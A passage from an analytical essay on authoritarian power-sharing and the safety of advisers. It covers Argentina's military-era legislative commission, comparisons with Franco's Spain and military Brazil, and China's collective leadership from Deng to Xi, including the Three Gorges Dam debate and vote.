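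Factions thus gave the delegates security that their terms of appointment did not, much as strong allies make a ruler keep promises in Boix and Svolik's model.

The argument rests on the officers' incentives. It would be stronger with evidence of commanders who wanted to dismiss a delegate but held back for fear of the reaction. Some delegates may have kept their seats because they voted as their commanders wished. In that case the Commission restrained the president, but its members relayed their commanders' views and had little independence. Voting totals can't show whether delegates were protected from dismissal or just obedient, and both were probably true at different times.

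### What the files record

The Commission received roughly 2,100 bills between April 1976 and December 1983, and about 23 percent of them did not become law. Authoritarian governments on average lost only 8 percent of their bills between 1969 and 1999. Argentina's failure rate was at least 21 percent under every president except Leopoldo Galtieri. It was about 12 percent under Galtieri, when the regime was preoccupied with war and sent the Commission less work.

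The 23 percent overstates how often the Commission openly refused a bill, because it includes bills the Commission returned, asked the government to withdraw, or never classified. Simison (2023), in *Legislaturas y disputa por las políticas públicas en dictadura y democracia*, puts explicit rejections at 3 percent. A request to withdraw a bill can be a polite refusal, but some of the other bills may have lapsed for unrelated reasons, such as a change of minister. The Commission suggested changes in just over 49 percent of cases, which is better evidence of regular influence.

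The Commission was especially active on bills that involved money. Its budget subcommittee received 463 bills. Of those it considered significant, the Commission recommended 84 percent for approval, usually with changes, and rejected 16 percent. Another 155 bills affected how the national government and the provinces divided money or power, and the results were similar. However, later laws altered 29 percent of the bills on national and provincial powers before the regime ended, compared with 6 percent of all bills.

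The junta accepted 82 percent of the Commission's recommendations on significant bills. Bonvecchi and Simison attribute this to the risk that, if the junta overruled the Commission, one of the armed services would block other business in return. But the rate would be just as high if the Commission's delegates had asked their commanders what they would accept before voting.

The behaviour of ministers is stronger evidence that the Commission did not simply approve whatever the president wanted. The economic team hurried a first package of policies through in the regime's first month, before the Commission existed, to avoid its review. Officials later described the Commission as a source of problems for their plans.

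### The revenue-sharing bill of 1979

In March 1979 Videla's government proposed to overhaul the rules for sharing revenue with the provinces. According to Bonvecchi and Simison's *Legislating with the autocrat* (2026), the provincial governors, who were themselves officers appointed by the regime, met members of the Commission and wrote to them opposing the bill. The Commission's final report rejected a crucial element of the bill, and the final law differed significantly from the government's version. Perez Quiroga (2026), in a review of Bonvecchi and Simison's book *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism*, credits the air force with the reversal and describes the outcome as the opposite of what the government had proposed.

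The governors owed their posts to the regime and could have kept quiet. If they had complained only to Videla, he could have ignored them, and the other services might never have known. The Commission gave them another audience, which included six officers from outside the army. It also kept a file on each bill, so an objection could reach all three services without anyone having to coordinate in secret.

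The governors also wanted money for their provinces, and the Commission was not a neutral judge of their claims. It could make the president face an objection even if the objection was wrong. If an independent economist had advised that the government's original formula was better, the Commission's officers would have had no obvious reason to listen.

### Who could get a hearing

According to Simison, the Commission presented itself as open to anyone "sufficiently informed and qualified" to comment on a bill. Its files, however, contain a great deal of business lobbying.

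Historians had argued that the largest business groups captured economic policy through officials in the executive. To test this, Bonvecchi and Simison mapped every recorded contact between businesses, the executive and the Commission over the budget subcommittee's bills. The subcommittee and the Commission's chairman had noticeably more contacts than the economy minister or the treasury. Industries that sold abroad or competed with imports were more active under Videla, Galtieri and the last president, Reynaldo Bignone, whose policies tended to hurt them. Other industries became more active under Roberto Viola, president in 1981, when policy turned against them. These patterns suggest that winning over the executive was not enough, although contacts are a poor measure of influence, since one conversation with a minister may achieve more than ten letters to a subcommittee.

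Bills on banking and rents show how much the outcome depended on who was affected. Officials and people from the private sector drafted a bill to reform financial institutions, and it became one of the bills the Commission discussed most. Interest groups, some of which had first learned of the bill from the press, sent letters and reports and attended meetings. The Commission made substantial changes that went against several of the economic team's aims.

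The government also wanted to end decades of emergency rent controls. The Commission left the rent bill almost unchanged, including an article that barred the executive from intervening in rents in future, and its files contain no evidence that any interest group took part. In Brazil, also under military rule, an elected Congress removed a similar article from a rent bill, and the resulting law favoured tenants. Argentine tenants, unlike Brazilian ones, could not vote against their legislators, and they apparently had no officers to speak for them.

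The even division of seats made it hard for any single faction to capture the Commission, but it did not make the members impartial. They were officers trained for military command, and civilian experts helped them judge bills on bank reserves and rents. Novaro (2026) notes in *Una dictadura sin dictadores* ("A dictatorship without dictators") that the Commission included many of these experts, far more than served in executive posts, and that their presence made lobbying easier. The experts presumably had no one to protect them if they offended a delegate, whereas a delegate who offended his commander had the support of a faction.

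### Spain and Brazil

Bonvecchi and Simison (2026), in *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism*, extend the argument to two other dictatorships. They expect a legislature to be influential if the factions in the ruling coalition are united and *embedded*, or rooted in organisations that give them their own resources and careers. Each faction can then credibly threaten the others, so none can dictate policy. Such regimes have *reviser* legislatures, which amend and reject many of the executive's bills. If one faction dominates, the legislature becomes a *notary*, which may amend bills but rarely rejects them. If the balance of power between factions keeps changing, the legislature moves between the two roles.

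Francisco Franco's Spain is their example of a notary. His coalition included soldiers, Catholics, monarchists, technocrats and members of the fascist Falange, but only his own faction was consistently united and embedded. In November 1957 his government sent the Cortes, Spain's legislature, a bill to overhaul the rules on taxes and spending. Members proposed 44 amendments, but Franco rejected most of them and the bill passed essentially as written.

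The Cortes may still have given Franco useful advice. Perez Quiroga explains that its amendments showed him how much support each proposal had, so he could withdraw an unpopular reform before opposition to it hardened. He never had to close the Cortes or purge its members. This suggests that advisers can be safe without powerful allies, because a ruler can tolerate criticism from people who cannot act on it. But the dictator's dilemma remains, because the amendments could not show him the changes that members were afraid to propose.

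Brazil's military regime of 1964 to 1985 kept an elected Congress with one official opposition party. Simison's figures allow a direct comparison with Argentina:

| | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Executive bills that did not become law | Over 23% | 8% |
| Bills explicitly rejected | 3% | 1.35% |
| Cases in which the legislature proposed changes | Just over 49% | 43% |
| Could the president legislate by decree? | No | Yes |

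Argentina's commission and Brazil's Congress proposed changes almost equally often, but the Brazilian regime's presidents had more ways to avoid those changes. They could veto all or part of a bill, and they issued more decree-laws than they sent bills to Congress. The executive also removed 186 deputies and nine senators in 22 purges, and in 1968 it temporarily closed Congress. Most of the legislators it removed belonged to the opposition, though some came from the government's own party.

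Bonvecchi and Simison link these swings to the rivalry between hard and soft lines in the armed forces. When the officers in the executive were less united, Brazil's Congress could frustrate tax policy and even force constitutional changes. When they were more united, they purged Congress or shut it. Argentina's nine officers seem to have been safer than Brazil's legislators, even though they had no voters behind them. A rival faction with troops could punish a commander for removing an officer in a way that voters could not punish a president for expelling a deputy.

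A comparison of three countries can't settle how much factions matter, especially since the regimes also differed in their rules on decrees and elections, which, according to the theory, result from factional balance. Within Argentina, the authors find that a larger number of factions is statistically associated with more amendments and rejections. They identify factions from each country's established historical literature, and Perez Quiroga notes that it is unclear how to do this for regimes where historians disagree or have done little work. The reasoning could also be circular if historians call a faction strong partly because it blocked a policy.

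### Balanced factions or weak ones?

Novaro's main objection concerns Argentina itself. He was responding to Bonvecchi and Simison's Spanish-language book, *Cómo gobernó la dictadura*, which disputes the common view that the president and his economy minister, José Alfredo Martínez de Hoz, decided policy between them. Novaro co-wrote an earlier history that treated the regime as largely chaotic, but he accepts that the new evidence refutes that view, because the officers kept to their rules even when they removed Viola from the presidency in 1981 and called elections after losing a war.

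But Novaro doubts that strong factions explain it. The book identifies four: hardliners, moderates who wanted to involve civilian politicians, free-marketeers, and developmentalists. Novaro argues that none of them kept its identity and support throughout the regime. Videla led the free-marketeers at first, but they practically dissolved in the crisis of 1981. The hardliners had the most military power but never agreed on a leader. The moderates could not agree on economic policy, since Viola opposed the free-market programme and the interior minister, Albano Harguindeguy, supported it. Galtieri was a moderate or a hardliner depending on the year and the issue. Massera and Harguindeguy also kept changing sides. Bonvecchi and Simison treat them as anomalous cases with factions of their own, which Novaro finds poorly justified.

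In Novaro's account, the officers kept to the rules because they were weak. No group could win, chains of command were breaking down in every service, and everyone feared that an open fight would destroy them all. The Commission's record fits this quite well. The share of bills that failed stayed above 20 percent under most presidents while the supposed factions dissolved and regrouped, which is surprising if the failures depended on particular factions. Novaro also notes that the Argentines copied their rules from Chile and Brazil, where stronger leaders produced very different results. Bonvecchi and Simison could reply that a faction's members may change while the balance between factions survives.

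The disagreement matters for how to protect advisers. If strong factions protected the delegates, an adviser would be safest in a regime with several powerful, well-organised groups. If mutual fear protected them, advisers might lose that protection as soon as one leader gained control of his own service. Fear also made it hard to govern. Novaro thinks the vetoes stopped Martínez de Hoz from cutting public spending and stabilising the financial system. The minister then relied more on cheap imports and an overvalued currency to fight inflation, and shielded those policies from lobbying.

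### Repression and war

The Commission never really reviewed some of the regime's worst decisions. The junta planned its first repressive laws before the coup and imposed them before the Commission existed, and the Commission merely ratified them afterwards. The regime also killed thousands of people illegally, which required no bill. Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, describes the bodies that replaced Congress under military rule as "advisory bodies without legitimacy". These bodies could restrain a president on behalf of other officers, but they offered the regime's victims no protection.

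The Commission also had no say over war. The junta and the high commands alone decided, following their own rules, to invade the Falkland Islands, or Malvinas, in April 1982. Collective leadership was no better a safeguard than it had been in Moscow in 1979. Novaro argues that it may even have made war more likely, because officers who disagreed about taxes and elections could still unite against an enemy. The campaign against left-wing guerrillas had held the regime together in its first years, and once it ended, the officers looked for another enemy.

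Argentina nearly went to war with Chile, which disputed its claim to islands near the Beagle Channel. The junta and the senior commanders had agreed to fight, and some units were already carrying out the order, when President Videla turned to the Vatican and the United States to stop it. He had to go behind his colleagues' backs to do so, and Novaro considers this the only time that Videla broke the regime's internal rules, which were meant to restrain the president.

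## China's collective leadership, 1978–2012

Argentina's officers designed their junta to stop one of their own from becoming another Onganía. China's senior Communists had a worse experience of one-man rule to avoid repeating, because Mao Zedong had driven many of them from office during the Cultural Revolution. After Mao died in 1976, his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, headed the party, government and armed forces at once. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged, returned in 1977 and had pushed Hua aside by the end of 1980. Over the next three decades, Deng and his successors adopted rules and habits that were supposed to keep the top leader first among equals.

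The party had already tried collective leadership in 1956, when it put a six-man Politburo Standing Committee in charge, with Mao presiding. The historian Alice Miller writes in *The 18th Central Committee Leadership with Comrade Xi Jinping as General Secretary* that Mao was having second thoughts by 1959 and soon began working against the system. The Standing Committee that the party named in 1969 never met.

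### Rules against another Mao

In February 1980 the party issued principles for its internal political life. They made party secretaries equal to the other members of their committees and required the minority to accept the majority's decision. They also banned flattering leaders, giving them birthday presents, and naming streets or schools after them.

In *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership* (August 1980), Deng Xiaoping blamed Mao's mistakes less on Mao's character than on a system that could push even good people in the wrong direction. He argued that party committees had taken all power for themselves, and that their first secretaries had then taken it from the committees. This left decisions to a few officials, who made mistakes. Deng wanted first secretaries to have one vote like everyone else, leaders to hold fewer posts at once, and nobody to keep an office indefinitely.

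| Rule or habit | What it was meant to prevent | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decisions, with one vote for the secretary | A leader deciding alone | Party principles, 1980 |
| No party chairman | A successor with Mao's authority | Party constitution, 1982 |
| Two consecutive terms for the state president | Rule for life | State constitution, 1982 |
| Regular reports from the Standing Committee to the full Politburo | A few leaders bypassing the rest | Party rules, 1987 |
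| Retirement from the Politburo at 70, later 68 | Old leaders blocking younger ones | Unpublished, 1997 and 2002 |
| A separate policy area for each Standing Committee member, and decisions by consensus | One person controlling every field | Mostly habit |
| No prosecution of Standing Committee members | Ruinous struggles between leaders | Habit |

Deng also had a more immediate purpose. Zhao Ziyang, who replaced Hua as premier in 1980, believed that the speech was partly an attack on Hua's accumulation of posts. Zhao secretly recorded his memoirs during almost sixteen years under house arrest, and the political scientist Joseph Fewsmith reviews them in *What Zhao Ziyang Tells Us about Elite Politics in the 1980s*. Zhao recalled Deng remarking in the early 1980s that the Soviet Politburo could simply meet and send troops to Afghanistan, and asking whether America could do that. The Soviet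 General Staff had opposed that decision. Deng wanted several people to share decisions, but he didn't want anybody outside the leadership to slow them down.

### What the rules left out

The two-term limit applied to the presidency, a largely ceremonial post in 1982, but not to the general secretary of the party or the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army. In 1992 and 1993 the party also gave Jiang Zemin, its general secretary, the top posts in the state and the military. This restored much of the concentration of power that Deng had objected to in Hua, although someone else remained premier.

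A leader could use the restraint of a retirement age against his rivals. In 1997 Jiang introduced the limit of 70, which forced out Qiao Shi, although Jiang himself stayed on at 71. Qiao had in many ways been better qualified than Jiang for the top job in 1989.

The influence of retired leaders was an even larger gap in the rules. Deng gave up his seat on the Standing Committee in 1987, but the party's leaders privately resolved to keep referring important questions to him. He usually summoned them to his house. In Zhao's memoir, Deng goes to the leadership compound for a meeting only once. The leaders also had to consult other veterans, such as the economic planner Chen Yun, and these veterans had followers throughout the ministries. Zhao complained that even as general secretary he could scold the head of the Propaganda Department but not replace him.

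Deng decided to remove Hu Yaobang, Zhao's predecessor as general secretary, and did so at a special "party life" meeting in January 1987. Chen Yun kept asking whether the meeting was legal, but Deng cared only about the result.

Jiang learned from Deng's example. When he handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002, he stayed on as chairman of the military commission and had the Standing Committee enlarged from seven members to nine, which made room for two more of his protégés. Fewsmith (2021) argues in *Balances, Norms and Institutions* that Jiang may have been stronger after he retired than before. Hu never managed to appoint his own followers as vice-chairmen of the military commission in his ten years as general secretary.

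The unwritten rules could also prevent serving leaders from acting together. In the early 1980s Hu Yaobang, who led the party, wanted faster growth, while Zhao, who led the government, wanted more efficient production. They agreed on most other things but rarely discussed this difference. Fewsmith infers that senior leaders were not supposed to meet informally, because others would suspect them of forming a faction. Zhao said that he never learned why Hu disagreed with him. In March 1983 Deng called both men to his house and sided with Zhao. Such a rule may have prevented plots, but it left disagreements for Deng to settle and made resistance to him harder to organise.

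### Farming and a divided leadership

The best evidence that divided leadership helped advisers comes from agriculture. In August 1962 Deng Zihui, a veteran revolutionary who ran the party's rural department, spent a night trying to persuade Mao to let families farm land under contract. Mao told Deng he had not done a single good thing in ten years, and the party soon abolished his department.

Household farming contracts, which some provincial leaders had tried in 1961, became national policy in January 1982. In *Pluralism powered China's rural reform*, Zhao Shukai, who joined the party's rural research office that year, explains what had changed. Farmers had wanted the contracts all along, but after 1977 neither Hua nor the divided group of veterans who followed him could impose a single line. Wan Li, the party chief of Anhui province, could therefore let contracting spread while other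 leaders still opposed it. By 1982, the central leadership had little choice but to approve it.

Zhao Shukai writes that the leading researchers in his former office had previously worked for the State Agricultural Commission, where they drafted several documents against household contracts. Their director, Du Runsheng, also published articles against the contracts before he led the drafting of the reform documents that made him famous. Political competition may have freed these researchers to say what they had always believed. They may also have followed the side that was winning, in which case rivalry among leaders changed what advisers said without making them more independent. Du's history suggests some of both, since he had lost a post in the 1950s for opposing Mao's rush to collective farms.

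### Zhao Ziyang's reform institutes

When Zhao became premier, most ministries were conservative and knew little about markets. He deliberately supported research institutes outside them, as the economist Barry Naughton describes in *China's Economic Think Tanks* (2002). Young economists dominated three of these: Du's Rural Development Research Centre, the Economic Reform Institute under Chen Yizi, and a section of the Institute of Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Each promoted its own reform programme, and between 1984 and 1986 they argued extensively about which was best.

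A junior researcher with a good idea could get a quick hearing. Late in 1987 Wang Jian, a 33-year-old at the State Planning Commission, and a few other economists told Zhao that industries along the coast should produce for export. They argued that this would help with a shortage of raw materials and a surplus of rural workers, both created by earlier reforms. Zhao adopted the strategy, but he needed Deng's authority to carry it out, as Andrew Nathan points out in *Politics*.

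Conservatives had research offices too. Deng Liqun, a party ideologist (no relation to Deng Xiaoping), ran one inside the party Secretariat. Zhao said that Deng Liqun had long used it to gather material against other people and to cast doubt on reform. This resembled the capture in Joseon, where factions placed their own men in the offices of criticism. In July 1987 Zhao and four other leaders met at Deng Xiaoping's house and closed the office. Its conclusions may have been biased, but closing it showed that the winners of an argument could abolish the losers' source of advice. The closure also angered Chen Yun and other elders, who turned against Zhao.

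By late 1988, with inflation high, several elders were writing to Deng to demand Zhao's dismissal. Deng refused until the student protests of the following spring. On 17 May 1989 he called the five members of the Standing Committee and Yang Shangkun, the state president, to his home. Zhao asked for a softer line towards the students, and Hu Qili supported him. Li Peng and Yao Yilin attacked Zhao, and Qiao Shi took no clear position. Deng, who had no vote on the committee, then decided on martial law. Zhao later said Deng might have imposed it even if all five had disagreed.

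Soon after their patron lost power and the army crushed the protests in June, the government dissolved the Economic Reform Institute and the Rural Development Research Centre. Economists at the academy went through months of criticism and self-criticism, and Bai Nansheng, a researcher from the rural centre, spent nine months in jail. Chen Yizi fled abroad. He had urged talks with the protesters, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dissident Chen Yizi, former aide to Zhao Ziyang, dies in Los Angeles* (2014), so the authorities were not punishing him only for his economics.

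The institutes were safe as long as Zhao had Deng's support, but no rule protected them. Rivalry among the elders gave Zhao room to experiment in the early 1980s, but it helped to bring him down in 1989, and his researchers had no allies among his opponents.

Organisations with less distinctive views survived better. The State Council's Development Research Centre, formed from three older centres rather than built around one programme, housed economists of many kinds. It survived with moderate damage and took in agricultural economists from the institute that had closed. Chen Xiwen, a later head of its rural research, became perhaps the most influential agricultural economist in China. Naughton adds that the centre had no reputation for defending unpopular opinions, which may partly explain why it lasted.

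The centre could still contradict a powerful man when others agreed with it. Zhu Rongji, who dominated economic policy from 1993, was inclined to distrust the "processing trade", in which factories import parts without duty and export the finished goods. The centre's economists argued strenuously for keeping it, and the foreign trade ministry supported them. On grain, almost every economist opposed Zhu, but apparently no comparable ministry backed them. He restored much of the state's monopoly and rebuked his critics. Disagreeing was safer in 1998 than it had been in 1962, since a rebuke was a mild penalty, but it did not improve the policy.

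### The Three Gorges study

The proposed Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze, the largest hydroelectric project in the world, led to a much more formal system of advice. In 1986 the water ministry invited 412 experts to reassess it, according to both China Daily's *Naysayers helped gorges project* (2006) and *Scientific Verification Is the Basis for Correct Decisionmaking of Major Project*, by the engineers Pan and Wang (2001). The experts worked in fourteen panels, on subjects such as sediment, flood control and resettlement. Each panel wrote a report and asked its members to sign it.

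Accounts differ on how many experts refused to sign. *A List of Specialists Whose Views on the Three Gorges Project Differ* (1994), published by Three Gorges Probe, a news service run by opponents of the dam, gives nine names from the official *People's Daily*. The same publisher's *A Directory of the Advisors and Experts in Each Experts' Group* (1994) names eleven, or twelve counting a man whose entry is garbled. The counts probably differ because the newspaper included only those who submitted a written dissent. The directory lists the same nine as having done so, while the others seem to have withheld their signatures without one. By either count, about 2 or 3 percent of the experts refused.

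That percentage understates the disagreement, because the directory also names thirteen experts who signed after voicing objections. One of them, the ecologist Ma Shijun, had argued that the dam would do the environment more harm than good. Pan Jiazheng, the engineer who led the experts and supported the dam, had once opposed it. He said in 2006 that its critics had made the research more thorough.

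But the ministry that wanted the dam also organised the study and chose whom to invite, so it could get a favourable report without threatening anyone. The list in *People's Daily* included 28 specialists with opposing views who were not on the panels, among them the hydrologist Huang Wanli.

Those who did get onto a panel seem to have been fairly safe. *People's Daily* printed the dissenters' names the day after the legislature approved the dam, which suggests that the party did not mean to hide or punish them. One of them, the flood-control engineer Lu Qinkan, was still objecting in 2000. In *The Initial Program of Storing Water at a 156-Metre Level*, he and 54 others complained that the builders were abandoning a cautious first stage that the legislature had approved.

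Critics who took their case to the public fared worse. *Yangtze! Yangtze!*, a book of essays against the Three Gorges Dam, came out in February 1989, in time for the annual session of the legislature. In April the government said it would not start building for at least five years. It banned the book that October, and two members of the group in charge of the study accused its authors of "bourgeois liberalization", the party's term for Western political ideas. *The Comeback of the Three Gorges Dam (1989-1993)* (Shi and Ji, 1994) gives the opponents' account of what followed.

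Two elders, Wang Zhen and Wang Renzhong, revived the project in 1991. Wang Zhen called Li Rui, the project's best-known critic, a counter-revolutionary. Li, a former secretary to Mao, replied that they could arrest him, but nobody did.

### The leaders' questions and the legislature's vote

An enlarged meeting of the Standing Committee discussed the Three Gorges Dam in February 1992. The leaders asked better questions than the Soviet Politburo had asked about Afghanistan in December 1979. Li Ruihuan raised flood control, resettlement and sediment. Song Ping said the sediment model was not yet reliable enough to give figures. Yang Shangkun reported that the Academy of Military Sciences opposed starting under the existing plans. Qiao Shi wanted the public to hear opposing views, and Jiang Zemin warned against putting political labels on opponents. But Jiang also told everyone to end the debate,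 and the meeting backed the dam.

The leaders thus offered the critics some personal protection while cutting off their influence. On government orders, newspapers had already filled whole pages with favourable articles. Officials took about 3,500 people, including members of the legislature, the National People's Congress, on tours of the site. Every delegate received a glossy set of books in favour of the dam, but each delegation shared one set of opposing papers. When Huang Shunxing, a delegate from Taiwan, tried to speak against the project, the chairman had the sound system turned off.

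On 3 April 1992, 1,767 delegates voted for the Three Gorges Dam, 177 voted against it, and 25 did not vote. Our China Story's *China passed report on construction of Three Gorges Dam* puts the abstentions at 664, but Shi and Ji give 644. About a third of the delegates therefore withheld their support (32.9 percent by the first count, 32.4 percent by the second), though fewer than 7 percent voted no. Some of those who abstained were objecting to being poorly informed. Qian Guoying, a delegate from Qinghai, said this left him no choice but to abstain.

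Jiang had made dissent easier by not ordering party members to vote yes, as general secretaries usually did. The delegates won one concession, a line in the resolution calling for further research into the problems already identified. They had less success with the budget. The official estimate was 57 billion yuan before the vote and 75 billion a year later, or 224 billion with inflation and interest. The dam eventually cost about 180 billion, which Pan counted as a saving against the 224 billion estimate.

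Experts on the panels had a procedural right to put their objections on file. Critics outside the panels relied more on their own standing. Bo Yibo, another elder, told the February meeting that someone must explain the decision properly to Li Rui and three other prominent opponents. Rivalry had helped to delay the dam in the 1980s, when Sichuan's provincial government and hundreds of delegates wanted smaller dams upstream first. Several leaders had doubts, but by 1992 none was willing to fight over it. This was the free-rider problem again, because any leader who blocked a project that two elders and Premier Li Peng wanted would have faced the consequences alone.

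### Did the norms ever bind anyone?

Miller makes the strongest case that collective leadership was real. After 1982 the Standing Committee brought together the heads of the party, government, legislature and army. After 1987 the Politburo met about once a month, and by 2002 Standing Committee members ran all the main groups that coordinated policy. In 2015 she argued that Xi Jinping, general secretary since 2012, was still working within this system. He led three powerful new groups, but at least two other Standing Committee members sat on each.

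Her evidence comes largely from party documents, official media and lists of posts. These are good sources for how the party organised its work and how it wanted the leadership to look, but poor evidence of whether a member dared to contradict the general secretary. Xi's removal of the presidential term limit in 2018 shows that the formal distribution of posts was a bad guide to his power, though it does not prove that the system had always been a fiction.

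Fewsmith concludes that elite politics never became institutionalised. In his view, real institutions need a third party to enforce the rules, and China had only norms, which leaders could bend, and balances between powerful people, which shifted when someone lost power or died. Deng had personally picked Hu Jintao ten years before the 2002 handover, which many scholars nonetheless took as proof that the party had solved succession.

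Hardly any autocracy could meet Fewsmith's standard, because by Svolik's definition no dictatorship has an independent authority to enforce agreements. A fairer test is whether other leaders enforced the rules on the top leader. By that test, the same succession looks more favourable to Miller. Jiang probably wanted his aide Zeng Qinghong to succeed him. In 1997, the year Deng died, Qiao Shi told senior party members that Deng had chosen Hu and that the Standing Committee had agreed. Five years later, Jiang gave way. He was the most powerful man in China and had little reason to fear defying Deng, who was dead, but everyone who mattered knew what had been decided and would have recognised a breach. This is how Myerson thinks shared expectations restrain a ruler. The restraint was limited, since Jiang kept command of the army and nobody made him give it up on time.

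Joseph Torigian, a historian of Chinese and Soviet politics, doubts the usual explanation that Deng defeated Hua because the party preferred reform and collective rule. His *Prestige, manipulation, and coercion* argues that leaders win such struggles through personal prestige, old ties, the manipulation of several decision-making bodies, and politicised soldiers and secret police, and that those who have won wars do especially well. Hua held every top post and had Mao's blessing, but Deng had commanded armies. Deng's relations with Chen Yun also fit this account. Chen had joined the Politburo years before Deng but lacked his military experience, and Deng became the paramount leader.

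Torigian also doubts that policy divided these leaders. He told Democracy Paradox, in *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), that the politics of the 1980s depended on managing one's relationship with a top leader who was suspicious and hard to read. *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao and the Origin of Xi Jinping's Strongman Rule* (2023) instead describes a contest between conservatives and reformers that lasted from the 1980s until 2017. Advisers have better prospects if the second view is right, because leaders who disagree about policy need people to supply them with arguments. Zhao Shukai's history of household farming supports that view, but the fate of Zhao Ziyang and his institutes supports Torigian's, since years of successful economic advice did not protect them once Deng lost patience.

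Deng let his colleagues argue about grain, exports and prices, on which he had no fixed opinion or was willing to wait, but not about the party's control of politics. Advisers were therefore reasonably free on technical subjects until a dispute became political, and they could not always predict when that would happen.

Torigian gives institutions a small role. He thinks they can explain why leaders avoid breaking rules without a reason, and why losers usually accept defeat. This modest restraint gave the people around the leaders some protection. Hua lost his posts and lived on in retirement, and Zhao played golf under house arrest. A minister who defended an adviser in the 1980s or 1990s risked his career, while under Mao or Yeonsangun he might have risked his life.

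Advice did not flourish in the years when power was most evenly spread. Under Hu Jintao, Jiang could block appointments and Hu could set the tone, but neither could govern effectively. Deng Yuwen, an editor at the Central Party School's newspaper, could write that the decade had seen no progress and perhaps some retreat. Much of the elite evidently agreed. In Fewsmith's account, serving and retired leaders gave Xi a mandate in 2012 to clean up the corruption that had spread during that decade, which helped strengthen him before he ended their influence.

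## China under Xi Jinping, 2012–2026

In November 2012 Xi Jinping became general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party and chairman of its Central Military Commission on the same day. Hu Jintao had waited two years for the second post. The party also cut the Politburo Standing Committee from nine members to seven, five of whom would be too old to stay on after 2017. Gueorguiev (2018), in *Dictator's Shadow*, interprets these arrangements as a sign that senior Communists wanted a stronger leader. Over the next fourteen years they lost most of their means of restraining him, often through changes that broke no written rule.

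### Anti-corruption cases

Before Xi, members of the Standing Committee could expect to retire safely. Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen the police and the courts until 2012, received a life sentence in 2015. Shirk's *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) lists him among six powerful figures whom Xi accused of plotting to seize power, without giving details. The others were Bo Xilai, a Politburo member whose fall began before Xi took office; Ling Jihua, once Hu's chief aide; the generals Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong; and Sun Zhengcai, a possible successor to Xi. By Gueorguiev's count, 35 members and alternates of the Central Committee fell to corruption charges in Xi's first term, compared with four in Hu's ten years.

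Many of these people were probably guilty. Johnson (2026), in *Late Stalinism in Beijing*, argues that virtually all senior Chinese officials are corrupt in some sense, because they hand out contracts and permits with little scrutiny. If nearly every minister has taken money, a leader who controls the investigators can use corruption charges to remove any of them he likes, and anyone thinking of opposing him has to assume that the investigators have a file on them.

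The prosecutions also gave Xi a reason to stay in office. Gueorguiev points out that Xi might have avoided revenge later if he had kept to precedent and left Politburo members alone. Once he had jailed Zhou, a successor could do the same to him or his associates.

Other leaders could not easily meet to discuss any of this. *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the old suspicion of informal meetings persisted. Xi also revived Mao's sessions of criticism and self-criticism, at which even Politburo members had to pledge their loyalty. Shirk thinks these rituals make it harder for other politicians to organise against Xi. A member who privately disagrees hears all his colleagues promise their support and can't tell which of them are pretending. Xi can't tell either, so the pledges don't help him identify potential conspirators.

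### Leading groups and the army

Under Hu, each Standing Committee member had run his own policy area. Xi took over much of this work through *leading groups*, party committees that coordinate several ministries and often have more influence than the ministries do. By 2016 he held twelve top posts. Hu, and Jiang Zemin before him, had held seven of these, and the other five were new. One of the new groups, for "comprehensively deepening reform", could deal with anything from financial markets to pollution. It usually met every month, and Shirk describes it as a more powerful shadow of the State Council, the premier's cabinet.

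Gueorguiev stresses that Xi did not simply seize his colleagues' jobs. The premier, Li Keqiang, kept the National Energy Commission, for example, and nothing in the party's rules prevented a general secretary from creating new groups. This shows a limit of Svolik's argument that formal bodies help allies notice when a ruler breaks the rules. Li could see that another committee was doing the cabinet's work, because he was one of the three Standing Committee members who served as its vice-chairmen. But Xi had broken no rule, so Li had no clear violation to rally his colleagues against.

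In the military reorganization of 2015 and 2016, Xi replaced the General Staff Department with a Joint Staff Department and the old regional commands with five theatre commands, all under the Central Military Commission. A "chairman responsibility system", which the party codified after its 2017 congress, reserves all major defence decisions for the commission's chairman. One officer told Shirk that generals had administered the army under Hu, whereas Xi ran it himself. In 2018 the commission took sole control of the People's Armed Police, a force of more than 600,000 that it had previously controlled jointly with the State Council.

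Some of these changes had sound military reasons, since the old regional system suited an army that expected to fight on land. But the changes left Xi as the only civilian with authority over any troops. Marshal Zhukov's aircraft helped save Khrushchev in 1957, and the KGB's support helped remove him in 1964. If a majority of the Politburo had turned against Xi after 2018, it would have had no comparable force to call on unless officers were willing to disobey their chairman.

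### "Core" status and the end of voting

In October 2016 the Central Committee named Xi the "core" of the leadership, a title that Deng Xiaoping had given to Jiang but Hu never received. A year later the party wrote Xi's name and "thought" into its constitution. The "core" title brought no formal powers, but it made disagreement more dangerous. As Gueorguiev observes, an objection to a policy or an appointment could now look like an objection to Xi.

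Before the party congresses of 2007 and 2012, several hundred senior officials voted in straw polls on candidates for the leadership. The results were secret and only advisory. In 2017 Xi replaced the polls with interviews, speaking to 57 senior figures himself while his colleagues interviewed another 290 ministers and officers. Official media justified the change by saying that Zhou, Sun and Ling had rigged earlier votes, according to South China Morning Post's *How Xi Jinping's end to China's collective leadership model*. The accusation is plausible, since candidates had good reason to trade votes. Xi is widely thought to owe his rise to the 2007 poll, in which he reportedly beat Li Keqiang.

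Interviews change what officials can learn about one another. Suppose that forty of them consider a candidate unfit. In a secret poll, they can vote against him anonymously, and whoever counts the votes will see that forty people agree. In an interview, each has to tell a superior directly, without knowing whether anyone else will. Most will probably praise the candidate. Gueorguiev notes that consultation lets information pass up to superiors but not between officials, which protects the leader from coordinated opposition but means that he hears fewer honest opinions.

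The 2017 congress also ended without a chosen successor to Xi. Xi and Hu had both been chosen at least five years before they took over. An official who disliked Hu's policies in 2010 could therefore attach himself to the next leader and wait, but after the 2017 congress, officials who disliked Xi's policies no longer had that option.

In March 2018 the National People's Congress voted by 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions, to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency. Gueorguiev thinks this signalled Xi's intentions more than it enabled them, because no written rule limited his other two posts. The old limit had still been useful to the people around him, because everyone in the elite would have known in March 2023 whether Xi had broken it. In Myerson's theory, a shared expectation of this kind can restrain a ruler. Any delegate with doubts could also see from the vote how few others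 would act on theirs. In 1992, by contrast, about a third of the same legislature had declined to support the Three Gorges Dam.

### The leadership of 2022

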